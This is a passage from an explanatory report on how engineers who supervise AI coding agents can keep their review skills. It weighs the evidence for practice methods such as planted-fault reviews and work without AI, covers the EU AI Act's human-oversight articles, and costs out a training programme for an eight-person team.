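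This evidence is not very strong. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33, so the true effects could be very small. Maier and colleagues had planned to test only for effects in the direction they predicted. Both results would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a standard two-sided test.

The reward had no clear effect on either outcome, but it made people use the assistant less, perhaps because some avoided it altogether. The results don't rule out that the reward reduced requests for full answers as much as the feedback did, and money might have worked better than points.

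The feedback seems to have helped mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The feedback didn't make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores, but access to AI hadn't done much measurable harm to those predictions in this experiment, so there was little to correct.

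An agent could give an engineer similar feedback, for example by pointing out that they had approved the last 12 payment changes without running any of them. That might help, but the study's participants were doing fractions, which is very different from reviewing code. They also took the test immediately after practicing, and it didn't require them to catch an AI's mistakes.

### Giving people work an agent could do

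Engineers who can choose may never work by hand, because the agent is faster. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the system that distributes work should occasionally assign people tasks it would otherwise give to an agent, to keep them in practice. They accept that this would make the work slightly less efficient.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose a version for juniors. The system would track what each junior can do and assign tasks just beyond that level. An agent might provide a template at first and give less help as the junior improves. They prefer this to having juniors watch agents work.

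Nobody has tested either proposal. One difficulty is choosing the tasks. Engineers who get only small, routine ones won't practice the design decisions that are hardest to review. If the tasks are urgent, a manager with a deadline will be tempted to hand them back to the agent. The company could set aside a few tasks each month, choose them partly at random, and allow extra time for them.

### Who pays, and who could require it

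The employer would normally pay for practice, since it keeps the savings from using agents. But much of the benefit is accidents that never happen, and a rival may hire the engineers who have kept their skills. Airlines are also tempted to save on practice, but those in the US all have to follow the same rules. Few programmers work under similar rules. Large customers could ask a supplier how many planted faults its reviewers catch, and insurers could consider the answer when setting prices.

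Governments could require practice where mistakes can do serious harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of trouble
- stay aware of automation bias
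- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires proof that those people could do the work without AI, or that they catch any particular share of its mistakes. A bank could probably comply by giving its staff a course on its loan software, without testing whether they notice a bad decision.

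The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Article 14 would normally not cover an agent that writes refund code for a shop.

A stricter law could require both recent practice and regular tests, as aviation does. The tests should involve reviewing realistic work with faults known to the examiners, because how well people do the work unaided is only an indirect measure of how well they oversee it.

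### The evidence for each method

The table ranks the methods by how strongly the evidence suggests that they help people catch a machine's mistakes.

| Method | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewing known faults with quick feedback | Programmers caught more hidden faults in AI-written code in a second round | May not last beyond one session |
| 2. Taking back control for a while | People noticed more automation failures afterwards | Probably improves attention, not skill |
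| 3. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | People relied less on wrong advice in one experiment | Made little difference to radiologists |
| 4. Rehearsing varied, unexpected failures | Nine of ten pilots landed safely, compared with two of ten | No clear sign that pilots identified the failures sooner |
| 5. Feedback on one's use of AI | People solved more fraction problems alone | Nobody had to catch an AI's mistake |
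| 6. Regular work without AI | Pilots who fly by hand more often do it better | No good test of whether it improves review |
| 7. Assigning people tasks an agent could do | None yet | Untested |

Regular work without AI ranks low because nobody has properly tested its effect on review, not because studies have found that it fails. It may be the most important method if reviewing alone doesn't maintain the skill, so a cautious company would include some of it.

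### A programme for one team

Suppose the shop has eight engineers who supervise its agents and work about 160 days a month between them. They could combine several of these methods:

| Activity | Days a month for the whole team |
|---|---|
| Each engineer does a task without AI for one day a month | 8 |
| Each spends an hour every two weeks reviewing code with known faults, and gets the answers straight away | 2 |
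| Each gets five planted faults a month in normal reviews, at 15 minutes each | 1.25 |
| Each spends five minutes listing possible failures before reviewing each of the month's ten riskiest changes | 0.8 |
| Everyone spends half a day each quarter on an unannounced failure in a copy of the system | 1.3 |
| Someone prepares the faults and exercises | 3 |
| Total | About 16 |

This would take about 10% of the team's time, or two days a month per engineer, which is more than a few hours of training but far less than writing all the code by hand again. A shop that can easily recover the money from a double refund might use only the planted faults and the list of possible failures, while a company whose software controls medical equipment might reasonably do more.

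The tasks engineers do without AI should come from the agents' normal workload and include some design work. The hour spent reviewing changes with known faults should also include sound changes, so that engineers practice approving good work. Managers should see only the team's overall results, with individual results shown only to the engineer concerned, to reduce the temptation to game the test.

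Comparing the quiet sessions with normal reviews can also show whether engineers need a lighter workload or more practice doing the work. If a new automatic check reliably catches the same faults, the team can stop practicing for those and plant harder ones.

The monthly day without AI accounts for half of the programme's cost and is one of the least tested methods. A team of eight engineers is too small to show whether it works, but a company with 20 such teams could randomly assign ten to the full programme and ten to the programme without that day. If after a year both groups caught the same number of planted faults and raised equally few false alarms, the company could reasonably cut back on the day without AI.
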